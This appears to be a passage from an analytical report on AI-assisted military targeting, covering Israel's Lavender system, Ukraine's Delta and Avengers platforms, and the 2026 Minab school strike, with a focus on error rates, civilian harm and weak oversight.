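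Including rescue workers in the training data also affects other people. A rescue worker may phone many strangers near the site of an explosion. A model that learns to treat this pattern as a sign of militancy will also raise the rating of an ambulance driver with no connection to Hamas. Another source asked whether someone who helped Hamas without pay, or who had left it years ago, was an operative. Somebody had to answer such questions, at least implicitly, before training could begin.

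The definition also affects how accurate the system appears. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the trainers, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result. A stricter definition would have given a lower figure.

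At its largest, the list had about 37,000 names. According to the Guardian, US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90% of those listed were members, the list contained 33,300 members, more than the top of that range. Some of the excess could be members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low. But a broad definition of membership would also produce this excess, and officers told Abraham that the definition was at times broad enough to include police and civil defence staff.

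### Lowering the threshold

In earlier wars, intelligence staff had to "incriminate" a person before the military could attack them at home. They cross-checked the evidence that the person was a senior commander, found the home and established when the person was there. Staff could do this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target it could attack at home, whatever their rank, and it did not know who most of the junior members were.

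The sample result of 90% led the military to approve general use of Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to examine why the software had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described continual pressure to supply more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

A lower threshold can be justified if missing a target would do more harm than a mistaken strike, as with the launchers in the invented district. But B. says the threshold was lowered because the force was running out of people to attack. By his account, the demand for targets determined the threshold, which in turn determined how many people were wrongly listed.

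Officers then entered names from the list into tracking programs. One, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a tracked person entered his family home. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision and said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the voice on the phone was a man's. The armed wings had no women, so a woman's voice indicated a mistake. This check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

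### What the figures imply

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. This figure cannot show how many people were killed by mistake, because nobody has published how many people on the list the military attacked. The estimate also assumes that the sample was representative of the list at its largest. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of roughly 3.4 percentage points either way, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. That margin does not account for later changes to the threshold. If officers lowered it after the test, the added names were probably wrong more often than the earlier ones.

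The 10% doesn't cover every kind of error either. The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but a strike also depended on whether the right person still had the tracked phone. If that was true nine times in ten (an invented figure) and the two kinds of error were independent, only 81% of the alerts would have concerned an actual member.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight hours a day could finish in under three days. This assumes that every name was reviewed once and that B.'s pace was typical, although he was describing only his own work. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 officers could complete in eight working days. The targeting directorate alone had hundreds of staff. Ten minutes is far too short for the old incrimination procedure, but it is long enough to look at some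 of the evidence behind a rating. A lack of staff may explain why the military gave up the full procedure, but it explains the 20-second check less well.

One source defended the short check, saying that in war there was no time to incriminate every target and that officers' time was better spent on senior commanders. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Both arguments have some force if the alternative is a rushed or vengeful human decision. But the military could also have attacked fewer junior members, whom one source called "garbage targets" because he considered them so unimportant.

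### Limits on civilian deaths

The sources also described a second number, the civilians whom officers could expect to kill in a strike on one person. It varied with rank and changed during the war:

| Target | Period | Reported limit or expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking militant | Earlier wars | 0 |
| Low-ranking militant | First weeks | 15 by one account, up to 20 by another |
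| Low-ranking militant | After the first week | Reduced to 5, then raised again |
| Brigade commander (Ayman Nofal) | 17 October 2023 | About 300 |
| Battalion commander (Wisam Farhat) | 2 December 2023 | More than 100 |

The figures for the two commanders come from a later part of Abraham's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. An officer called A. gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. A limit of 15 or 20 permits an attack while everyone is at home, but a limit of 5 forbids it. B. complained that the lower limit made attacks very difficult for this reason. Choosing to look for people in their homes therefore made the limit matter much more than it would have for attacks on military positions.

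The limit applied to an estimate, and B. said officers often couldn't tell how many people were in a building and hardly counted in the first week. Three sources said the IDF used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house. The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that aircraft systems calculate the release point precisely, and that most of the munitions it used were guided.

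US forces have used similar numbers. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said the figure for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. He needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. US officers used the number to determine when to ask a superior, whereas A. described the Israeli figure as advance permission to kill up to 20 civilians without asking anyone.

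Proportionality requires a judgement about each attack, so a fixed allowance for a whole class of targets is hard to defend. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some cases and clearly not in others. A limit can still protect civilians if a commander also assesses each strike that falls within it. The sources say this assessment did not take place for junior targets, but the IDF says its procedures require it for every strike.

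### The military's account

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

The IDF's longer account, last updated on 19 October 2026, describes the procedure. An analyst must independently examine the intelligence and decide whether a person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after considering legal and other advice. A suggestion from the Gospel, or a person's presence in Lavender, can never be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF also argues that the tools reduce errors by giving analysts quicker access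 to relevant and current information.

The two accounts differ less over what Lavender contains than over how officers used it. Officers may treat a database of ratings as a list of confirmed militants even if it isn't one. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the sources say the military relaxed its practice for a period. Records of how often analysts rejected a name, and how long they took, would help settle the matter, but the IDF gives neither figure, nor an error rate.

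The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a militant is the hardest of its denials to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture shows that the unit had a system of this type and had used it in the May 2021 fighting, but he did not name Lavender, so it doesn't prove that Lavender worked this way.

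### Testimony and documents

The lecture, its slides and the IDF's own statements are among the firmest evidence. The IDF has confirmed the existence and general purpose of both tools. In December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it said that the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties. By then the IDF had struck more than 22,000 targets.

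Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that in May 2024 researchers found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The military seems to have published it by accident. The data related to monitoring people's movements and projecting civilian harm from attacks in particular areas, and included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

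The numbers for Lavender have weaker support. Four anonymous officers gave the figure of 37,000. The sample result also comes only from the sources, and nobody has published the test. The 20 seconds and the lowered threshold come from B. alone. The Guardian's report does not independently confirm any of these claims, because Abraham shared the six accounts with the newspaper before publication. But the Post's three sources independently support the scoring.

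The limit on civilian deaths is better documented than the other numbers. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. The newspaper had reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said they remained lawful.

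The sources also disagree about timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Approval to automatically adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, so if E. is right, the least supervised use of the software had little time to affect that bombing. Other sources describe a longer period, and one says tens of thousands of people from the list went into the tracking programs a few weeks later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but accepts that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems.

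In August 2025 the outlets that had published the Lavender accounts reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database. It listed more than 47,000 people as active members of the two armed wings and recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The share of fighters could be higher, because the database would not include militants whom Israel had never identified. The IDF disputed the figures. Because the database lists more people than Lavender did, it weakens the suspicion that Lavender's 37,000 names were too many. However, the armed groups had recruited since 2023, and the newer list also depends on how someone defined a member.

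Ynetnews reports a dispute within the military over the quality of intelligence produced with AI. Three sources said that technical skills had gained priority over earlier methods. Unit 8200 had long let junior analysts take warnings directly to senior officials, and some feared that reliance on AI had weakened this practice.

### Experiments on automation bias

B. called himself a "stamp of approval", which sounds like automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

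Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), used a task closer to Lavender's. In two experiments, more than 500 people looked at briefly displayed images, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell substantially.

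These results make it plausible that officers would defer to a rating, but they don't show how often. The participants were members of the public who knew that nobody would die. Trained officers might resist bad advice better, or might defer more readily under fatigue and pressure. Participants in Holbrook's experiments also formed their own view before they received advice, whereas an officer with 20 seconds and a voice recording had almost nothing to check the software's rating against.

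Automation bias may also be the wrong explanation. Abraham's sources say the military told them to treat Lavender's result much like an order. An officer who does so is following an instruction, not making a psychological error, so to change what he does, his superiors would have to withdraw the instruction rather than train him on bias.

### Lawyers, courts and parliament

Military lawyers were closest to these choices. Sources told the Guardian that in earlier wars a legal adviser signed off on the decision to incriminate a person. A. said that after 7 October the military's international law department gave "sweeping approval" for high civilian casualties. If so, the lawyers were approving a setting for thousands of strikes instead of examining each target.

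The department belongs to the Military Advocate General, who also decides whether to open criminal investigations. The same office may have to judge strikes that followed its own advice. Its reviews begin with individual incidents, and the IDF says that it examines "exceptional" ones. If the military expects a threshold to be wrong about one person in ten, the resulting errors are not exceptional, and investigators could examine many strikes one by one without reviewing the threshold. Few examinations have had a public outcome. The British research group Action on Armed Violence followed 52 cases that the military had said it was investigating or would investigate, and reported in 2025 that 88% had stalled or closed without a finding of fault.

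Israel's attorney general, a civilian, can review the Military Advocate General's decisions on investigations. But the attorney general also normally represents the government in court and relies largely on the military's evidence.

In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, the Supreme Court required the military to have thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activities before attacking them for allegedly taking part in hostilities. It also required an independent investigation after each such attack. Checking whether a voice is male would hardly meet the verification requirement. The government could answer that members of an armed group are lawful targets because of their membership, and so are not civilians in the court's sense. But that answer assumes that the list correctly identifies members.

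A petitioner would also need to know whom the military had listed and at what threshold, and both are secret. The judges can examine classified material without the petitioner present, so secrecy does not rule out a review. But they have been reluctant to intervene during the war. In March 2025 they unanimously rejected a petition from human rights groups over the supply of aid to Gaza.

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the intelligence services mainly through its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, which does much of this work in closed session. Aida Touma-Sliman, an Arab member of the Knesset, discussed the Lavender reports publicly, and the UN secretary-general said he was "deeply troubled" by them, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database. Neither could order the military to disclose a threshold.

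International courts deal with broader accusations. South Africa's case at the International Court of Justice rests on the Genocide Convention, so the judges could consider the limits on civilian deaths as evidence of intent, but could not rule on whether each strike was proportionate. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants mainly concern the deprivation of food and other essentials. To prosecute someone over Lavender, the court would need evidence of who set the threshold and what that person knew about its errors. Israel is not a member of the court and rejects its jurisdiction.

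### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft, one of Unit 8200's suppliers, cut off the unit's access to some services in September 2025 over surveillance, not Lavender. The journalists who reported on the intelligence database had revealed in August 2025 that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with much of the data in the Netherlands. Their sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. The reports did not establish that Lavender ran on Azure.

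Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report it opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and he thanked the journalists for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

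Microsoft could switch off the services because they ran in its own data centres, a power Anthropic lacked with the US military's version of Claude. But Microsoft knew little more than Anthropic about what its customer was doing. It does not look at customers' content, and relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails. Employees had protested about the company's work with Israel for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed some of them.

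Microsoft's decision appears to have had little effect on Unit 8200. The unit reportedly moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August report, weeks before Smith's announcement. An Israeli official said the decision had not damaged the military's capabilities. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. If a supplier withdraws storage or computing power, a customer that has already copied its data and owns its targeting software can continue elsewhere with the same definition of a militant and the same threshold.

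## Ukraine's Delta: a system developed by the military that uses it

Ukraine, like Israel, develops targeting software inside its own defence establishment. But it talks openly about the software and lets companies and allies train models on its data. The main system, Delta, is a set of programs built around a shared digital map. Soldiers use it on ordinary phones, tablets and laptops to mark enemy positions, watch drone video and plan attacks. It has about 250,000 users, according to *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا*, Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of a Le Monde investigation.

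### From volunteers to the defence ministry

In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka flew drones to find targets for Ukrainian artillery in the east of the country. Its reports reached the guns through a chain of radio messages, and by then the target had often moved. The group's co-founder, Yaroslav Honchar, said they built Delta to solve this problem, partly with NATO money (Dnes.bg's *Украйна има ново оръжие*, retelling a New York Times report). In 2016 some of the volunteers joined the armed forces and formed an experimental unit, A2724, which developed the first version (Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*).

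Early users could add entries to the map with little checking. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* reports that inaccurate entries accumulated until commanders could no longer tell which reported equipment was real. The developers later added satellite intelligence and about 350 surveillance cameras, which users could check entries against.

The military leadership disbanded A2724 in January 2021. Later that year its former commander, Colonel Marat Utiushev, took charge of a new innovation centre in the defence ministry, which now develops Delta. Delta had only about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022, and the developers moved its data to servers abroad to protect it. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates Delta's transfer from Aerorozvidka to the ministry to 2023 and its official adoption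 to August 2024. Front-line troops had therefore used Delta for about two and a half years of full-scale war before the state adopted it. In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered its use at every level.

### What the map records

Delta draws on drone video, satellite images, radar, radio intercepts, GPS trackers and reports from soldiers. During the defence of Kyiv it also included reports from civilians who saw tanks pass their homes. Staff in eight cities near the front combine this material. By late 2024 soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to the system each month.

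Each object on Delta's map has a classification, an image and details of its source, so a user can contact the person who reported it, for example to check whether a vehicle is really a launcher. CSIS adds that Delta keeps all its data, so an investigator could look up the same entry years later.

The ministry also influences what soldiers report. Units earn points for reporting targets more than 20 km beyond the front line, and extra points if someone confirms a hit, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. The bonus should discourage invented reports, but a unit that reported a crane as a launcher would presumably still earn it if someone confirmed that the crane was hit.

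### Detection in drone video

Delta has two main programs for drone video. Vezha lets drone crews, artillery and command posts watch footage together and classify what they see. Avengers, the ministry's AI platform, automatically searches the footage for equipment.

The New York Times report describes an underground command post where screens marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to attribute to either side in orange. When a Russian soldier running along a tree line showed up in red, the duty officer typed in his coordinates. A diamond appeared on the map of every nearby unit, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. Commanders say Delta has cut the time from detection to strike from about 20 minutes to between three and five (RBC-Ukraine's *Секрет украинских побед*).

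Marking uncertain identifications in orange is sensible because it alerts the officer to them. But orange covers only doubt about which side something belongs to, and none of the colours in this account stands for civilians.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has published two accuracy figures of 70% for Avengers, which may measure different things. In autumn 2025 it said that the software was about 70% accurate at identifying separate items of equipment and took 2.2 seconds on average to detect one. In 2026 the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reported that the software detects 70% of all enemy targets.

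The first figure could mean that 70% of detections are correct, while the second means that the software finds 70% of the equipment in view. In September 2024 the ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. If only 70% of those detections were correct, 3,600 a week were false. If all were correct but covered only 70% of the equipment in view, the software missed about 5,100 pieces a week.

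The ministry doesn't say how it tested the software, how often Avengers labels a civilian vehicle as military, or what threshold it uses. It is unclear how the ministry knows what "all" the targets were. Testers usually compare a program's detections with what people found in the same footage, so targets that both missed would go uncounted. The ministry says that updates have significantly reduced false detections, but doesn't give the rate before or after. No independent accuracy test of Avengers is public, and neither is any count of mistaken strikes in which Delta played a part.

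### How a request becomes a release

Users can change some settings themselves, such as map filters and alerts for a zone or a type of object, and whoever runs a video stream decides who may watch it. Other changes go through the ministry's centre, whose development teams have grown from about 20 people before 2022 to at least 500. Soldiers can send the teams suggestions at any hour. Delta's lead developer, Artem Martynenko, counted more than 30 releases in 2022, or about one every 12 days.

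Mission Control, Delta's flight-planning tool, began with a request from the front. In the early days of the invasion, Ukrainian drone crews competed for radio frequencies, their missions overlapped, and their own side sometimes jammed them. The developers built a spreadsheet-like table in which each crew enters the time, place and purpose of a flight. By late 2024 crews were planning about 106,000 missions a month with it. Mission Control now also records attacks, and the ministry said in October 2026 that it held records of more than 3 million strike missions (RBC-Ukraine's *Німеччина першою отримає DELTA від України*).

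The 411th battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces, a front-line unit, wrote Vezha without waiting for the ministry. The ministry's centre then improved it and connected it to Delta in 2024. Public accounts of the two tools leave out how long either took and who at the centre chooses among competing requests.

The unit whose software keeps labelling port cranes as launchers could probably get the error fixed more easily in Ukraine than in the United States. One Ukrainian centre manages the map, the detection model and the labelled footage, so it could add a category for cranes without amending a contract. Retraining and testing the model would still take time, and a team that releases new software every two weeks may be tempted to shorten the testing.

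### What the state owns and what it buys

The Ukrainian state owns Delta and develops Avengers itself, so it doesn't need a supplier's permission to change them. The US Army may need such permission to change Palantir's software. CSIS mentions bureaucratic limits on hiring engineers and slow changes to regulations as drawbacks of state ownership, but finds that development has still been much faster than under Aerorozvidka alone.

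Ukraine depends on foreign companies for the servers that hold Delta's data, satellite images, and the Starlink internet service that connects many front-line users. Any of these suppliers could disrupt Delta by withdrawing its service, but they do not decide what Delta classifies as a launcher.

Palantir's role is closer to targeting. It has helped Ukraine with demining, battlefield intelligence and predicting where to direct fire, according to *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"* (Lunden, 2026). Public accounts don't explain whether Ukraine may modify that software. Some of the AI in Delta will also come from abroad, since NATO is integrating its own model (*From Civilian Science to Operational Impact*, NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026).

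Ukraine is also becoming a supplier. Under a letter of intent from November 2026, Germany may adapt Delta to its needs and build new functions, which is more than Palantir's standard licence allows. Germany will not receive Ukrainian combat data. The two countries still have to sign a separate agreement on the practical, technical and legal terms, according to LB.ua's *Німеччина першою отримає доступ до української системи DELTA* (2026).

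### Training models on battlefield data

Two platforms let outsiders train models on Ukrainian data. One belongs to Brave1, the government's programme for defence technology companies:

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | Brave1, on Palantir software | The ministry's innovation centre |
| Data | Ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, such as Shahed attack drones | 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, showing vehicles, infantry and aerial targets |
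| Open to | Ukrainian developers who pass a security check | Ukrainian and foreign companies, and partner governments |

More than 100 Ukrainian companies have joined the Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom's first purpose is to help interceptor drones find and destroy attack drones. A mistake in that task is less likely to kill a civilian than a mistake by a model that looks for infantry.

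The ministry doesn't say who labels the frames. Soldiers already classify objects in Vezha and on the map, so some labels may come from them. A developer who builds AI drones for the National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that good labels matter far more than model quality. Developers also complained that battlefield data varies widely in quality and is often scattered among units.

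Cabinet Resolution No. 310 of March 2026 governs access to the ministry's software for training models. The admission criteria the ministry lists cover sanctions and ties to Russia or occupied territory, but not how an applicant tests its models or what it plans to use them for.

Companies may not copy, extract or pass on the data. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of the resolution by the law firm Asters, explains that companies train and test their models without direct access to the databases. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, but each company signs an agreement that must cover the territory and duration of use, liability, and how the ministry will monitor compliance.

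It is less clear who controls a finished model. The resolution treats AI models developed under the scheme as military goods, and transfers abroad remain subject to export controls. The required contract terms that Asters lists do not include ownership of the trained model. The ministry could presumably end a company's access for a breach, but that would not undo the training already done.

In August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes one early trial that uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that Britain is also considering using the data for decision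 support and target identification. Data that Ukraine collected to find Russian soldiers may help a British system detect demonstrators. The British announcement mentions no Ukrainian limit on such uses, although Ukraine could write one into its access agreements.

### Oversight under martial law

The cabinet, not parliament, has made most of the rules on defence data and technology. Besides Resolution 310, it issued rules for buying and testing new military products in April 2026 and rules for licensing state-owned defence inventions in July. Parliament received two competing bills on defence innovation in May (Verkhovna Rada's *Висновок на проект Закону України «Про оборонну інноваційну діяльність»*). Voters can't replace their representatives for now, because Ukrainian law bars elections under martial law.

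The defence minister is the obvious person to answer for Delta, but at least three people have held the post since August 2025. There has been turnover at the centre too, where the ministry dismissed Utiushev in February 2025, reportedly without giving his team a reason (dev.ua's *If I am not needed in the IT field with my background*).

Investigators have done more to hold people to account, at least over money. Delta's rival was Dzvin, a command system that the ministry ordered from a private company in 2016. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) says the company had no experience in software development and delivered only 10 of 200 planned functions. NABU's *Corruption in defense* puts the loss at 246 million hryvnias and names three former senior officers among the suspects. The ministry adopted Dzvin in December 2022, even though an earlier audit had found serious faults. According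 to Censor.NET's *Embezzlement of UAH 246 million from "Dzvin" system*, former members of A2724 believe the military disbanded their unit to stop them criticising the project.

Developers have also objected through the press. When the military broke up two specialist IT units, soldiers complained anonymously to the news outlet Hromadske, and a member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, confirmed their account (ITC.ua's *Ukrainian Armed Forces disband IT units*). These disputes were about money, careers and the survival of projects, and none of them made an error rate public.

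General AI laws add little. The European Union's AI Act, which Ukraine would have to adopt to join the EU, excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence. Ukraine has ratified the First Additional Protocol, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons. If it has reviewed Avengers, it has not published the result.

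### Whether closeness to users replaces an outside check

Supporters of Delta's approach can point out that soldiers quickly find faults and reach the people who can fix them. The users' lives depend on the software, and some of its developers have served at the front. Until recently, units could also choose among rival systems. Kropyva, which is popular with artillery units, was among the three most used in a ministry survey. Units may have less choice in future, since Shmyhal said in 2025 that Delta would become "the only source for all data exchange" (Rozouvan, in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*).

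This closeness works best for correcting errors that hurt the users. If Avengers marks a Ukrainian truck as Russian, the truck's unit will complain the same day. But a family behind Russian lines whose van it marks as military has no way to report the error to the developers, and a drone crew that hits the van may never learn that it was civilian.

Soldiers also can't hold the ministry to account for a bad decision. The ministry develops Delta, orders units to use it, rewards them for what they enter and publishes the only accuracy figures. Because it wants to win, it has a strong reason to find missed targets but a weaker one to count civilians struck by mistake.

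An outside check need not slow the developers down. Delta stores the images, sources and mission records that an inspector would need to examine a random sample of past strikes. The ministry has already opened the system to one independent assessment of how well it protects its data, which covered more than 160 security requirements, according to Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment*. A similar assessment could measure how often Avengers misidentifies civilian vehicles as military.

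## The 2026 air campaign against Iran: tracing an error after a strike

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System (MSS) to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. On the first morning of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

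The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials have told journalists a good deal about what went wrong. Most spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has kept its investigation secret, so some details may be wrong.

### The pace of the campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Just Security gives the same number for targets "selected" in that time, ten times what it says the military could process before Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* uses the figure for targets suggested by Anthropic's Claude, then still part of MSS. Staff can reject a target the software suggests, or select one that forces don't attack that day. If all three reports are right, the military may have attacked nearly every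 target the software suggested. But journalists may also have used one number for different steps.

In his sworn declaration about Grok, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credits a government version of the model with a part in MSS workflows that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". That is about 500 targets a day, half the first day's pace. The passage Just Security quotes does not specify whether Grok ranked targets, summarised reports or did something more routine. The Pentagon filed the declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, where evidence that the military depends on Grok presumably helps the company.

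Airwars reportedly gave a total of 17,000 US and Israeli targets in 40 days, or about 425 a day. This total combines two air forces that use different software and procedures, so it is a poor guide to the American staff's workload.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each target. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would have 72 minutes for each. If the same teams had prepared the list over the previous month, working ten hours a day, they would have had 15 hours for each. Much of the list existed beforehand, and US intelligence had identified the Minab site as military years earlier.

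Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and MSS reduced much of that work to several minutes. The work includes judging how well each target fits the operation's aims, which is different from checking that a building is still what its file describes. Preparing targets early leaves more time for that check, but also for the building to change afterwards.

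### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, painted walls and play markings. The school had its own website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, but all were civilians.

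At least one American noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that in 2019 an intelligence analyst entered a remark about the site in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating its database entry.

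That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MIDB holds the national no-strike lists as well as the target lists, so staff should have protected the school in the same database that still carried its old label.

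The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used imagery nobody had updated for seven years. It would then date from about 2019, after the pitch and the painted walls had appeared. If the imagery was sharp enough, someone looking closely could have seen a school, so its age may explain less of the error than a label that nobody questioned. Most accounts say the building was labelled a Guard naval facility, but Newser, summarising The Washington Post, reports that the military had listed it as a factory and may have confused it with a nearby arms depot.

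In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts when a target's information needed to be verified again, and that senior officers had set these alerts aside (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). The sources also said that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, and that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a missile launcher has moved, but it can miss changes in how a fixed site is used, such as a building becoming a school.

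Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the commanders' reason. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing the same CNN report, a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list. The alerts apparently concerned the Guard base, and it is unclear whether the school building had its own entry and alert.

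### The approvals

Staff entered the site into MSS with its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers then created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In the usual process after that, according to Defense One (2026), a specialist matches the target with a munition, a lawyer tells the commander what effects the strike may have, planners build the war plan, and operations staff write orders for the units. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets.

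A commander can also order "target vetting", in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. This step is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but whether it used this process is unclear.

Several approvals protect civilians much less if everyone relies on the same file. Suppose 100 entries are out of date and five people check each one. If each person independently catches half of the bad entries, only about three get through. If all five read only the same label, the later checks add almost nothing to the first, and about 50 get through. The lawyer's review would have offered little protection if the lawyer relied on a file in which the target was listed as a naval facility.

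No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. A specialist might have looked outside the file, since the job includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years, and that it was unclear whether one would have raised questions about the site.

### Whether software contributed

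Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. But by September, officials from the Pentagon's investigation were telling the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in MSS and had expected MSS to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this.

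Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting weak intelligence, and that nothing showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

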